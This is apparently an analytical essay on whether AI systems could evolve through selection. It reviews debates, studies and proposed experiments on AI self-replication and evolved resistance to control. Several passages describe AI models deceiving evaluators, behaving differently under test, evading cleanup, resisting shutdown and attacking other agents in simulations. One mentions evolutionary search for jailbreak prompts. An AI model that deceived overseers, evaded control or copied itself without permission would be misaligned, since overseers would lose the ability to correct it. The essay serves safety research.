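If people select AI systems by their behaviour, a system can defeat the selection by misleading its evaluators. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in April that models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers can persist under ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks most of this is storytelling, because models learn from human writing. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like one, just as a model placed in a romance will write declarations of love. Evolved deception would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but AI companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people.

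Müller and colleagues respond that a system that can deceive and act has leverage over people, whether its deception evolved or came from training. It could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation.

Boudry replies that deception in biology benefits the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the trick works. He argues that a language model gets no such benefit, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

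That is probably true of a single conversation, but it is too strong a claim about versions of a model, because a version that seems better than it is can win a comparison and be installed on every server. The flattering update to GPT-4o passed its user tests, and in Harris's model deceptive systems gain computing power in the same way. This kind of deception does not need a motive. Some of the tiny programs that Cicala and colleagues evolved behaved differently during tests, and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) observed that simple organisms in Avida also evolved ways to thwart researchers' intentions.

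Retraining works against deception, as Boudry says, but developers can retrain only against the deception they detect, so whatever they miss remains.

### The resistance argument

Spraying a field kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think any control on evolving AI that isn't completely effective will likewise select most strongly for AI that gets around it. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that reproduce in the wild. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the magazine version of his essay, he points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated. The physician Steven Novella also accepts the argument in The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), and expects evolving AI to do better than bacteria because it could design its own changes instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

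Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are at large, and ten of them carry an inherited trait that makes them harder to find. Each cleanup removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The survivors then multiply tenfold before the next cleanup.

| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After one round and regrowth | 999 | 50 | 5% |
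| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| After three | 10 | 1,250 | 99% |

The total falls from 10,000 to about 1,050 and then to 350, so the control seems to work for two rounds. By the third round the total is rising again, and nearly all the copies are evasive.

Small changes to these numbers would change the outcome. If only 100 copies had been at large, there would have been a 90% chance that none were evasive. In that case, control would have left about one ordinary copy, and with a reproduction number of 0.1 its line would almost certainly have died out. Evasive copies could die out too. If control removed 95% of them, each would leave half a copy per round on average, so they would die out even though their share of the population would rise.

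Imperfect control therefore always favours evasion, but it produces a population that evades it only if an evasive variant exists and has a reproduction number above 1 while the control is in force. Similarly, doctors treat infections aggressively to eliminate the bacteria before a resistant one appears. Once resistant bacteria are present, though, killing the susceptible ones quickly can help the resistant ones by removing their competitors. The same could happen with AI systems competing for a small number of suitable machines. Defenders would have the best chance early in an outbreak, when copies are few and all alike.

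### Which AI systems could evolve resistance now

Resistance needs many generations, inherited differences, and survivors of each round of control. Existing AI systems and the software closest to them have these in different combinations:

| Population | Generations | Inherited differences | Survivors of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on their developer's servers | A few releases a year | Many, mostly put there by developers | Versions that pass the tests |
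| Downloadable models and their descendants | More, but still limited by how often people modify them | Many, put there by users | Most, since nobody can recall a published file |
| Self-copying AI in laboratories | Seven in the longest chain that Guan and colleagues saw | Almost none | None at large, as far as anyone has reported |
| Text that agents pass to one another | Ten or more | Many, from rewording | None in tests with a warning in the agents' instructions |
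| Computer worms | Very many | Few, except where people rewrite the code | Many |

No population clearly has all three without human help. Self-copying AI, which the resistance argument is mostly about, is the furthest from having them. Its copies have identical weights, so a method that detects one should detect the others in similar surroundings. Guan and colleagues' worm can adapt to each target, but a copy that finds a way past a defence passes on what it learned to its descendants only if it writes it down.

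Papadopoulos and colleagues came closest to testing resistance directly when they searched for a text that could overcome a warning in the agents' instructions. The texts had inherited variation and went through repeated selection, but none got past the warning well enough for selection to build on. A longer search or a weaker warning might have led to a different result, but the experiment shows that a control can be good enough to stop the process.

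Antivirus software has been removing computer worms for decades and always misses some, but the survivors rarely evolved because people wrote nearly all the improvements. People could also write improvements for AI, and programs can now automate part of that work. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that researchers have already used evolutionary search to find jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety training. In that search, a program produces successive generations of prompts toward a goal set by a person.

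Resistance could also develop without any escape if developers keep testing models, discarding the failures and building on the rest. The survivors would include both safe models and models whose faults the tests miss. There are few generations, but models can change a lot in each one. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes that every new model adds variation for selection to act on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping evolving systems in sandboxes until people understand them. The NESS reports that Novella doubts this is enough, since a deceptive system might behave well until its developers released it.

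### Whether traits that spread would harm people

Even if copies evaded control, they would not necessarily harm anyone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the rabies virus as an example. It shows that manipulation needs no understanding, but the virus's methods evolved over a very long time in mammals.

Rabies also shows that something can be deadly without spreading well. According to *Will there be a warning for the next pandemic?* (2026), the virus has infected people millions of times over the centuries, and nobody worries that it will begin to pass efficiently from person to person. Each time an animal virus infects people and fails to spread, it gives us more reason to think that related viruses are not close to causing a pandemic. In a simple example that starts with all possibilities equally likely, one failure nearly halves the estimated chance that evolution in the animal host is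 favouring the mutations a pandemic needs. After ten failures, the estimate is around 1%.

Failed escapes by AI systems would be reassuring for the same reason, but not for long. The calculation assumes that the source stays much the same between failures, but developers replace their models every few months.

Boudry also takes comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less deadly. A reader commented on his first essay that a parasite that depends on one species does better if it spares its hosts, since dead hosts infect nobody, and that parasites tend to do the most damage just after they jump to a new species. The reader concluded that an AI closely tied to people would face similar pressure to do them little harm.

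Selection favours less harmful systems only where doing harm reduces the number of copies. Rabies, which is nearly always fatal once symptoms appear, persists because it spreads before its host dies. Suppose an AI system on a hijacked computer uses a tenth of its capacity and makes one new copy every ten days. The owner notices nothing for 60 days, so it leaves six copies. A more harmful version makes one copy every two days but slows the computer so badly that the owner removes it after five days, so it leaves two and a half copies on average. Selection favours the milder version. But if a security company finds and removes every copy after five days, the milder version leaves half a copy on average and the more harmful one still leaves two and a half. Fast removal can therefore favour the more harmful version, although it also makes both much easier to drive to extinction.

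The comparison also covers only harm to the host. The owner of a hijacked computer is a kind of host, but a stranger whom the AI defrauds to pay for servers is not, and defrauding strangers does not harm the AI unless they can have it removed. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues more broadly that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually take some that people cannot do without. That would make AI a competitor, and competitors gain nothing by sparing one another. The paper's example is cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

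Boudry concedes one case of this kind, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction at the end of the last ice age. He thinks this case is a poor guide because escaped AI would have to compete with AI systems still working for people. His argument seems right for the near future, when defenders will have far more computing power than any escaped system. But it gives little indication of how much damage the escaped systems would do before they lost.

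### What an escaped system would keep

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals, which sometimes escape. The same reader corrected Boudry for calling wolves feral, since humans have never bred them. Feral dogs do descend from animals that people bred, and they still tend to have short jaws and curled tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI might similarly keep much of the docility its developers trained into it.

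Other animals have lost more of the traits that breeding gave them. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) found that feral mink had regained the brain size their ancestors lost in captivity. *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review, notes that domestication can make it harder for animals and plants to thrive in nature, but that many have returned to it anyway. Whether they thrive also depends on their surroundings. House cats live only around people in Europe, but they thrive in the wild in Australia because they have plenty of prey and no competitors (Kohl, 2025, *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*).

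An AI system could keep the traits bred into it better than dogs do. Dogs mix their genes whenever they breed, whereas a copied weights file still contains all of its safety training after a thousand generations. But selection would strongly favor copies that lacked some of that training. In the third round of Air and colleagues' experiments, a model refused more than three-quarters of the time. An otherwise identical version that never refused would have left about 4.5 times as many copies. With that advantage, it could go from one in a million copies to half of them in about nine generations.

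Exact copying would not remove a model's docility, but a person easily could by fine-tuning the model before releasing it. A system that escaped by accident would therefore probably stay docile for a long time, while one released by a criminal might lack that docility from the start.

Biologists also disagree about whether domestication requires human control. Boudry and Friederich define it by who controls reproduction. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the assumption that domestic species must be under human control. They count a population as domestic if it lives only in human-made surroundings and can sustain itself there. Kohl objects that this definition includes bed bugs but excludes broiler chickens. Whichever definition is right, today's AI models resemble broiler chickens, which would disappear if people stopped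 producing them. An AI that kept copying itself from server to server would be more like bed bugs, which depend completely on human homes although nobody wants them there.

### Precaution and the evidence for urgency

Müller and colleagues begin their reply with the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, Müller and colleagues think the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks share an intuition that regulation is urgent. This argument is odd because it relies on intuition, while the reply's title calls the threat "too grave to be left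 to intuition".

Boudry thinks the precautionary principle is biased against new technology because it counts the risks of adopting something but not the harm of going without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which left countries burning more fossil fuel, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. Boudry allows for a narrower principle, which he credits to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible.

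These examples are persuasive where precaution means giving up something valuable. Banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves would give up very little, and Boudry supports such a ban. The objection is stronger against the further measures that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose, which include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, review of adapters and merged models, and licensing. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the human control they want over AI reproduction as central, absolute and complete. Such control over published models would restrict millions of harmless copies.

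On urgency, Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues for the claim that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and Air and colleagues for unauthorised self-copying by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. But Air and colleagues told each model to break in and copy itself, so the copying was unauthorised only in that the model had to break into the target. The reply also sounds more alarmed than the April paper, which, according to The Brighter Side of News, said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. Air and colleagues' results, published in May, may explain some of the change, but Pan and colleagues' results dated from 2025.

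The two sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues asked in the April paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was that scientists already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. His doubt is reasonable, but it also weakens his reassurance about AI, because people may likewise fail to anticipate how AI will escape control.

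### What the remaining disagreement turns on

Both sides think that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and neither thinks this is happening yet. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce this way, whether by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between malware and antivirus software, and thinks it would threaten human existence only if an escaped system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. Müller and colleagues reply that feedback in AI development can speed itself up, so nobody should be confident about the timescale.

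They disagree most sharply over how many generations selection needs to produce something dangerous. Boudry speaks of millions of rounds of selection and reproduction before AI systems acquire drives of their own. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to need far fewer, because it can inherit what earlier systems learned and borrow working code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another.

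The number of generations a trait takes to evolve probably depends on the trait. In Tierra, one generation of a full population took roughly 300,000 steps of computation, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps, so parasitism evolved in about ten generations. It needed only one lucky change, in a language designed so that programs could survive such changes. A general drive for self-preservation would presumably take much longer. Ignoring a shutdown command or leaving a backup running could evolve more quickly, as parasitism did, since one edited line of instructions might be enough.

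They also disagree about whether people are still in control when thousands of them copy and modify models independently. In their letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh propose measures that would make control easier to check, including records of each system's ancestry, a ban on agents obtaining cloud computers by themselves, and signatures that developers can revoke. Revoking a signature would stop a copy only on machines that check for one, and a machine's owner could remove the check.

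## What evidence would show selection for copying

To show selection for copying, researchers would have to find that AI systems with a tendency to copy themselves left more surviving copies because of that tendency, and that the copies inherited it. Records of which systems descend from which would not be enough, because a trait can become common among related systems for other reasons. Developers may have put it there, its first carriers may have been lucky, it may have come with a model that people wanted for other reasons, or each system may work out the same behaviour for itself.

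### Four other reasons a trait can spread

Researchers can distinguish selection from deliberate design by comparing each system with its copies and counting the copies, because the Price equation has a separate term for each process. When developers edit a system, as OpenAI did in giving later models some of GPT-4o's warmth, the copy differs from its parent. Under selection, copies can match their parents exactly, and a trait spreads because systems that have it are copied more.

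Evidence of selection for copying has to come from comparing finished models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of one model as development, and looks for selection among whole models that people copy, modify, deploy or abandon.

The best way to test whether a trait spread by chance is to run the population again. A favoured trait should spread again, but one that spread by luck probably won't. Hintze ran populations of very small language models that wrote a program to copy and mutate their own weights. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working model had put a "#" in the middle of the line of code that mutates the weights, which makes the computer ignore the rest of the line. Models with this edit had no defective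 offspring, so they took over. The same edit is unlikely to have spread by luck in twelve separate populations.

A trait, such as a habit of ending answers with a joke, can also spread because the model that has it is popular for other reasons. To check whether the jokes helped, researchers could make two versions that differ only in the jokes, offer both, and count the copies of each. They could also add the jokes to an unrelated model and see whether it gains more copies than before.

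A capable system might also protect or copy itself because it reasons that this will help with its task. Such behaviour can appear in the first system that faces the situation, and unrelated systems should show it about equally often. Selection takes generations, and when researchers put all the systems in the same situation, descendants of systems that had the behaviour should show it more than the others do. Selection could still act on a reasoned habit if some lineages had it more strongly and passed it on.

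Existing tests of self-preservation cannot make this distinction because they test models once, with no generations to compare. It is also hard to tell from these tests whether the models reasoned about survival at all. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues that put 16 models in sudden crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. The models may have been solving the immediate problem, and some reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own survival.

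### Two million models and their parents

The largest record of AI ancestry comes from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models there. Each model's metadata can include its licence, task, supported languages, downloads and a tag naming the model its developer built it from. The researchers used these tags to build family trees. The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations, and some lines in the data run to nearly 40 generations.

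They measured resemblance by comparing the terms in two models' descriptions, giving rare terms more weight. They limited this part to fine-tuned models, which have one parent each. Models in the same family had much more similar descriptions than random pairs did, so the descriptions show inheritance.

Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite. If each child changed 15% of its traits at random, it would differ from its parent in 15% of traits and from a sibling in about 28%, because the sibling would have changed too. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction.

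Laufer and colleagues then followed individual traits from parent models to their children. Among about 320,000 parent-child pairs with known licences, the child's licence differed from its parent's 15% of the time. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes ran in the same direction, compared with about half if the changes were random. Licences moved from restrictive to permissive. For instance, models derived from Google's Gemma often carried licences without Gemma's limits on use, possibly in breach of its terms. Models also shifted from supporting many languages toward supporting only English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

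A trait can become more common without selection if children differ from their parents, a change that the Price equation puts in its transmission term. Suppose 100 models have one child each, and 20 of the children drop every language except English. English-only models become more common even though every model left the same number of copies. Software can cause such changes too. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which probably came from the tools people use for fine-tuning.

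Laufer and colleagues suggest that the changes reflect pressure from markets and from developers' habits. They may be right, but to show selection they would need to relate a trait to the number of descendants. A permissive licence is a plausible trait to test, because it lets more people build on a model. The data already link models to their descendants, so someone could take fine-tuned models with the same parent but different licences and compare how many children each had. More careful developers might also prefer permissive licences, so even a clear difference would need checking to see whether the licence caused it.

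The larger gap is that the traits are labels that developers wrote, which don't show whether a model recommends itself to users or leaves backups running. The number of Hugging Face pages also doesn't measure running copies, because a model with one page might run on a million machines or on none. A stronger study would give a few thousand related models the same behavioural tests and compare their scores with their numbers of descendants and downloads. It could then look for traits that lead to more copies than a model's usefulness explains.

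### Simulated agents that reproduce

Reproduction alone does not show selection, even in simulations where researchers can watch every birth and death. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Agents used 2 units of energy to take a step and 150 to make an offspring, gained 50 from a source, and died when their energy ran out. The instructions listed reproduction as a possible action but did not recommend it. Agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and where energy was plentiful their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps.

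Every agent had the same instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no trait that offspring inherited in altered form, so selection had nothing to act on. They attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

In another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side with no energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per model and prompt. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in attacks as a sign that the aggression was genuine. It fits at least as well with Boudry's view that models write whatever suits the story, since an inherited drive should not fall that much because of one sentence.

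*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents competed to survive, and stopped when all agents survived but only some could reproduce. The paper attributes the agents' behaviour to "genetic memory", its term for what the model learned in training. The behaviour changed with the rules and did not require generations of selection.

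*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes much closer to testing selection. Its agents live at most 100 steps, compete for scarce food and can choose to spend energy to reproduce. Each agent has scores from −1 to 1 for personality traits such as agreeableness and dominance. Offspring inherit these scores, and each score has a 50% chance of shifting by a random amount, typically about 0.3. A personality that led agents to have more surviving offspring could therefore spread.

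But none of the eight conditions in *TerraLingua* has randomly chosen parents, and without that comparison a change in personality would be hard to interpret. Populations in the main version lasted 1,671 steps on average, which requires at least 17 generations. Over that many generations, random shifts alone would typically move a score by about 0.85, nearly half the width of the scale. The experiment was designed to study culture, and its main results concern how long populations last and what notes and rules they leave behind.

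One of those results is still relevant because it shows that a few words in a prompt can greatly change how many offspring an agent leaves, which is the kind of difference selection could act on. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote more, neglected food and rarely reproduced, and their populations lasted only about 108 steps. All agents in a run had the same instructions, so this was not selection either.

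### A market with a control group

The clearest evidence of selection among language-model agents comes from Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of hard arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 for each token they wrote. The simulator replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

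A third, neutral condition had no money. The simulator removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors, with the same rewording. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 | 5.1 |
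| Charges for tokens | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal and copying | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 | 6.7 |

Nobody told the agents the rules, and they had no memory or feedback, so they could not have reasoned their way to these changes. Instead, their prompts changed, and by the end, agents in the market that charged for tokens had prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

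Accuracy also rose in the neutral group, from 38% to 67%, without selection. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model doing the rewording tends to produce prompts that encourage careful work. Without the neutral group for comparison, someone might attribute the first market's entire gain of 57 percentage points to selection, but the market finished only 27 points above the neutral group. That difference probably understates the effect of selection, because the neutral group replaced two agents per round while the first market replaced 0.74, so the neutral group went through more rewording.

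The second market also shows how a trait can spread because it is linked to another trait under selection. The market had no penalty for wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed. Models that write out their working get more answers right but use more tokens, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. An observer who knew only the outcome might have thought that the market rewarded mistakes. Researchers can easily remove the jokes from a joking model, but they could not easily separate two traits that come from the same way of solving problems.

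Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrate selection among AI agents of present-day ability, without superintelligence or scheming. They do not demonstrate selection for copying, because the simulator made all the copies and an agent could get copied only by making money.

In one of Hintze's experiments, selection acted on how accurately models copied themselves. Each of 100 tiny models had the same computing budget, which it split between training itself and writing offspring. The original model copied itself exactly about 5.5% of the time, and after 16 generations that figure was 92%. Two mutations accounted for the change. When Hintze measured their effect directly, the original made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts, a model with the first mutation made 12 in 21, and one with both made 21 in 25.

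In an earlier version of Hintze's experiment, the software chose parents by how few resources their training used, as a stand-in for how fast they reproduced, and ignored actual copying. In generation 17, a broken model that barely trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Hintze's models were designed to copy themselves from the start, so the successful version shows selection improving an existing ability, but it is weak evidence about whether a copying tendency would spread among agents built for other work.

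### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would combine features of these studies. It would use agents that can copy themselves but have other work to do, and nobody would tell them to copy or pay them for it. One design would go like this:

1. Researchers fill an isolated network of 200 machines with 200 agents. All run the same model, and they differ only in their text files, such as prompts, memories and skills.
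2. The agents earn computing time by doing ordinary work. An agent that runs out loses its machine, which becomes vacant.
3. Any agent can use its normal tools to start a copy on a vacant machine, at a cost in computing time. The copy inherits the agent's files with slight rewording.
4. A control population has the same number of births and deaths and the same rewording, but software chooses at random which agents to copy and which to remove.
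5. Every ten generations, the researchers take files from both populations, run them in an identical new environment, and record how often the agents copy themselves unprompted.

The two populations differ only in who leaves copies, so a lasting gap in copying tendency would be due to selection. If the agents' copying came only from the model's reasoning that copying is useful, both populations would copy at about the same rate from the start. Running ten pairs of populations would guard against chance results, because without a real effect the selected population would come out ahead in at least nine pairs only about 1% of the time. The researchers could also take the wording that spread and add it to the original agents' files, to test whether it causes extra copying or merely spread alongside something else that does.

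The experiment is feasible in principle. If 10 of the 200 agents began with a trait that gave them 10% more copies than the others, the trait would reach half the population in about 31 generations, or 31 hours at an hour per generation. A 1% advantage would take about 12 days, and random changes would hide the effect of a much smaller one. The starting agents must already differ in how often they copy themselves, or the experiment would only measure how long such differences take to arise.

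The work carries some risk, since success means breeding agents that copy themselves. Hintze denied models network access and let each write only to its own directory. Agents that copy themselves between machines need more access than that, so the whole network would have to be isolated. Using a weak model would also be safer than using a strong one. A second version could add an overseer that deletes unexpected copies, to test whether the kind of control companies use is enough to stop the trait from spreading.

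### What monitoring would have to record

An experiment can show that selection for copying is possible, but only records of real systems can show that it is happening. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess AI systems for five properties:

1. The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Its inherited parts, such as prompts and memories, persist and can pass to later versions.
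3. Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Something favours some versions over others, such as rewards, benchmark scores, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion.
5. The system can act on its surroundings through a browser, a command line, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

These cover the first three premises of the argument fairly well, but they have two weaknesses. Many office assistants that save notes and run commands would have most of the five properties without being dangerous, so the assessment needs some way to rank them. Selection can also act on a model that lacks the first property if people copy it. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o reached all of ChatGPT's users without starting any copies of itself.

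Rana and Singh want developers' ancestry records to cover prompts, memories, adapters, deployment settings and the models that score behaviour in training. They also want shutdown tests planned in advance and independent logs of risky actions. Ancestry records would show how each version differs from its parent, but to detect selection, developers would also have to record how many copies of each version ran, how long they lasted, who or what started them, and why they stopped. Anyone with that information could calculate how much of a trait's spread came from editing and how much from extra copies.

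### The thresholds that companies removed

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated self-replication as a reason to tighten safeguards or hold back a release, but both have since relaxed those policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger protections as its models become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI similarly moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, so the ability no longer holds up releases. Air and colleagues do not give OpenAI's reasons.

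Anthropic's reasons are clearer for the earlier change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has thresholds for weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic based these priorities on commissioned reports, expert advice and discussions with other companies. It also planned to test whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, as an early sign of automated research and of other abilities, "for example, autonomous replication". This shortcut is reasonable because a model that cannot do software tasks that take people a few hours probably cannot install itself on someone else's server.

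*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that little remained besides that passing mention. The old policy was about containment, which covers both a model copying itself out and theft of the model, whereas the new one was only about security. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to build on what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's (2026) list of changes describes three further versions up to 26 May 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions restoring the self-replication threshold.

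The threshold for AI research is a poor substitute for one on copying. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. But the same model was the most successful at copying in Air and colleagues' tests. The current threshold is higher still, at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and a model could copy itself long before reaching it.

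Removing a threshold does not stop research, and Anthropic published its tests of replication on household devices in October 2026. But the company can now decide for itself how to respond to a worrying result. Restoring the threshold would bring back a warning about copying ability, but it would not help anyone detect selection, which depends on what happens to many copies over time and can occur among models that fail every replication test.

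### Findings that would count against the claim

Because the claim is that selection could favour copying among present-day systems, one negative experiment would not refute it. The strongest evidence against it would be the decisive experiment failing under favourable conditions. In that case, the starting agents would differ in how often they copied themselves and their copies would inherit the difference, but copying would still become no more common than in the control populations, across several models and ways of earning computing time. That would suggest that the disadvantages of copying outweigh its benefits to an agent, and the premise that inherited differences lead to more surviving copies would be false for this trait even where conditions were most likely to favour it.

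The premise about inheritance could fail on its own. If instructions about copying disappeared within a few generations of rewording, or if agents routinely deleted them, even a large advantage would not accumulate. The tests in which a short warning stopped self-spreading text provide a little evidence against this premise.

Among models that people copy, a study of related models might find that usefulness, price, licence and the parent's popularity explain the number of descendants, and that behaviours promoting copying explain nothing further. Selection would then work as Boudry and Friederich describe, as breeding for what people want. The claim would hold only in its weakest form, in which a useful model spreads because people choose to copy it.

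Failing to find AI systems copying themselves across the internet would be much weaker evidence against selection. People make nearly all copies today, and a search for escaped systems would miss any selection among those copies.
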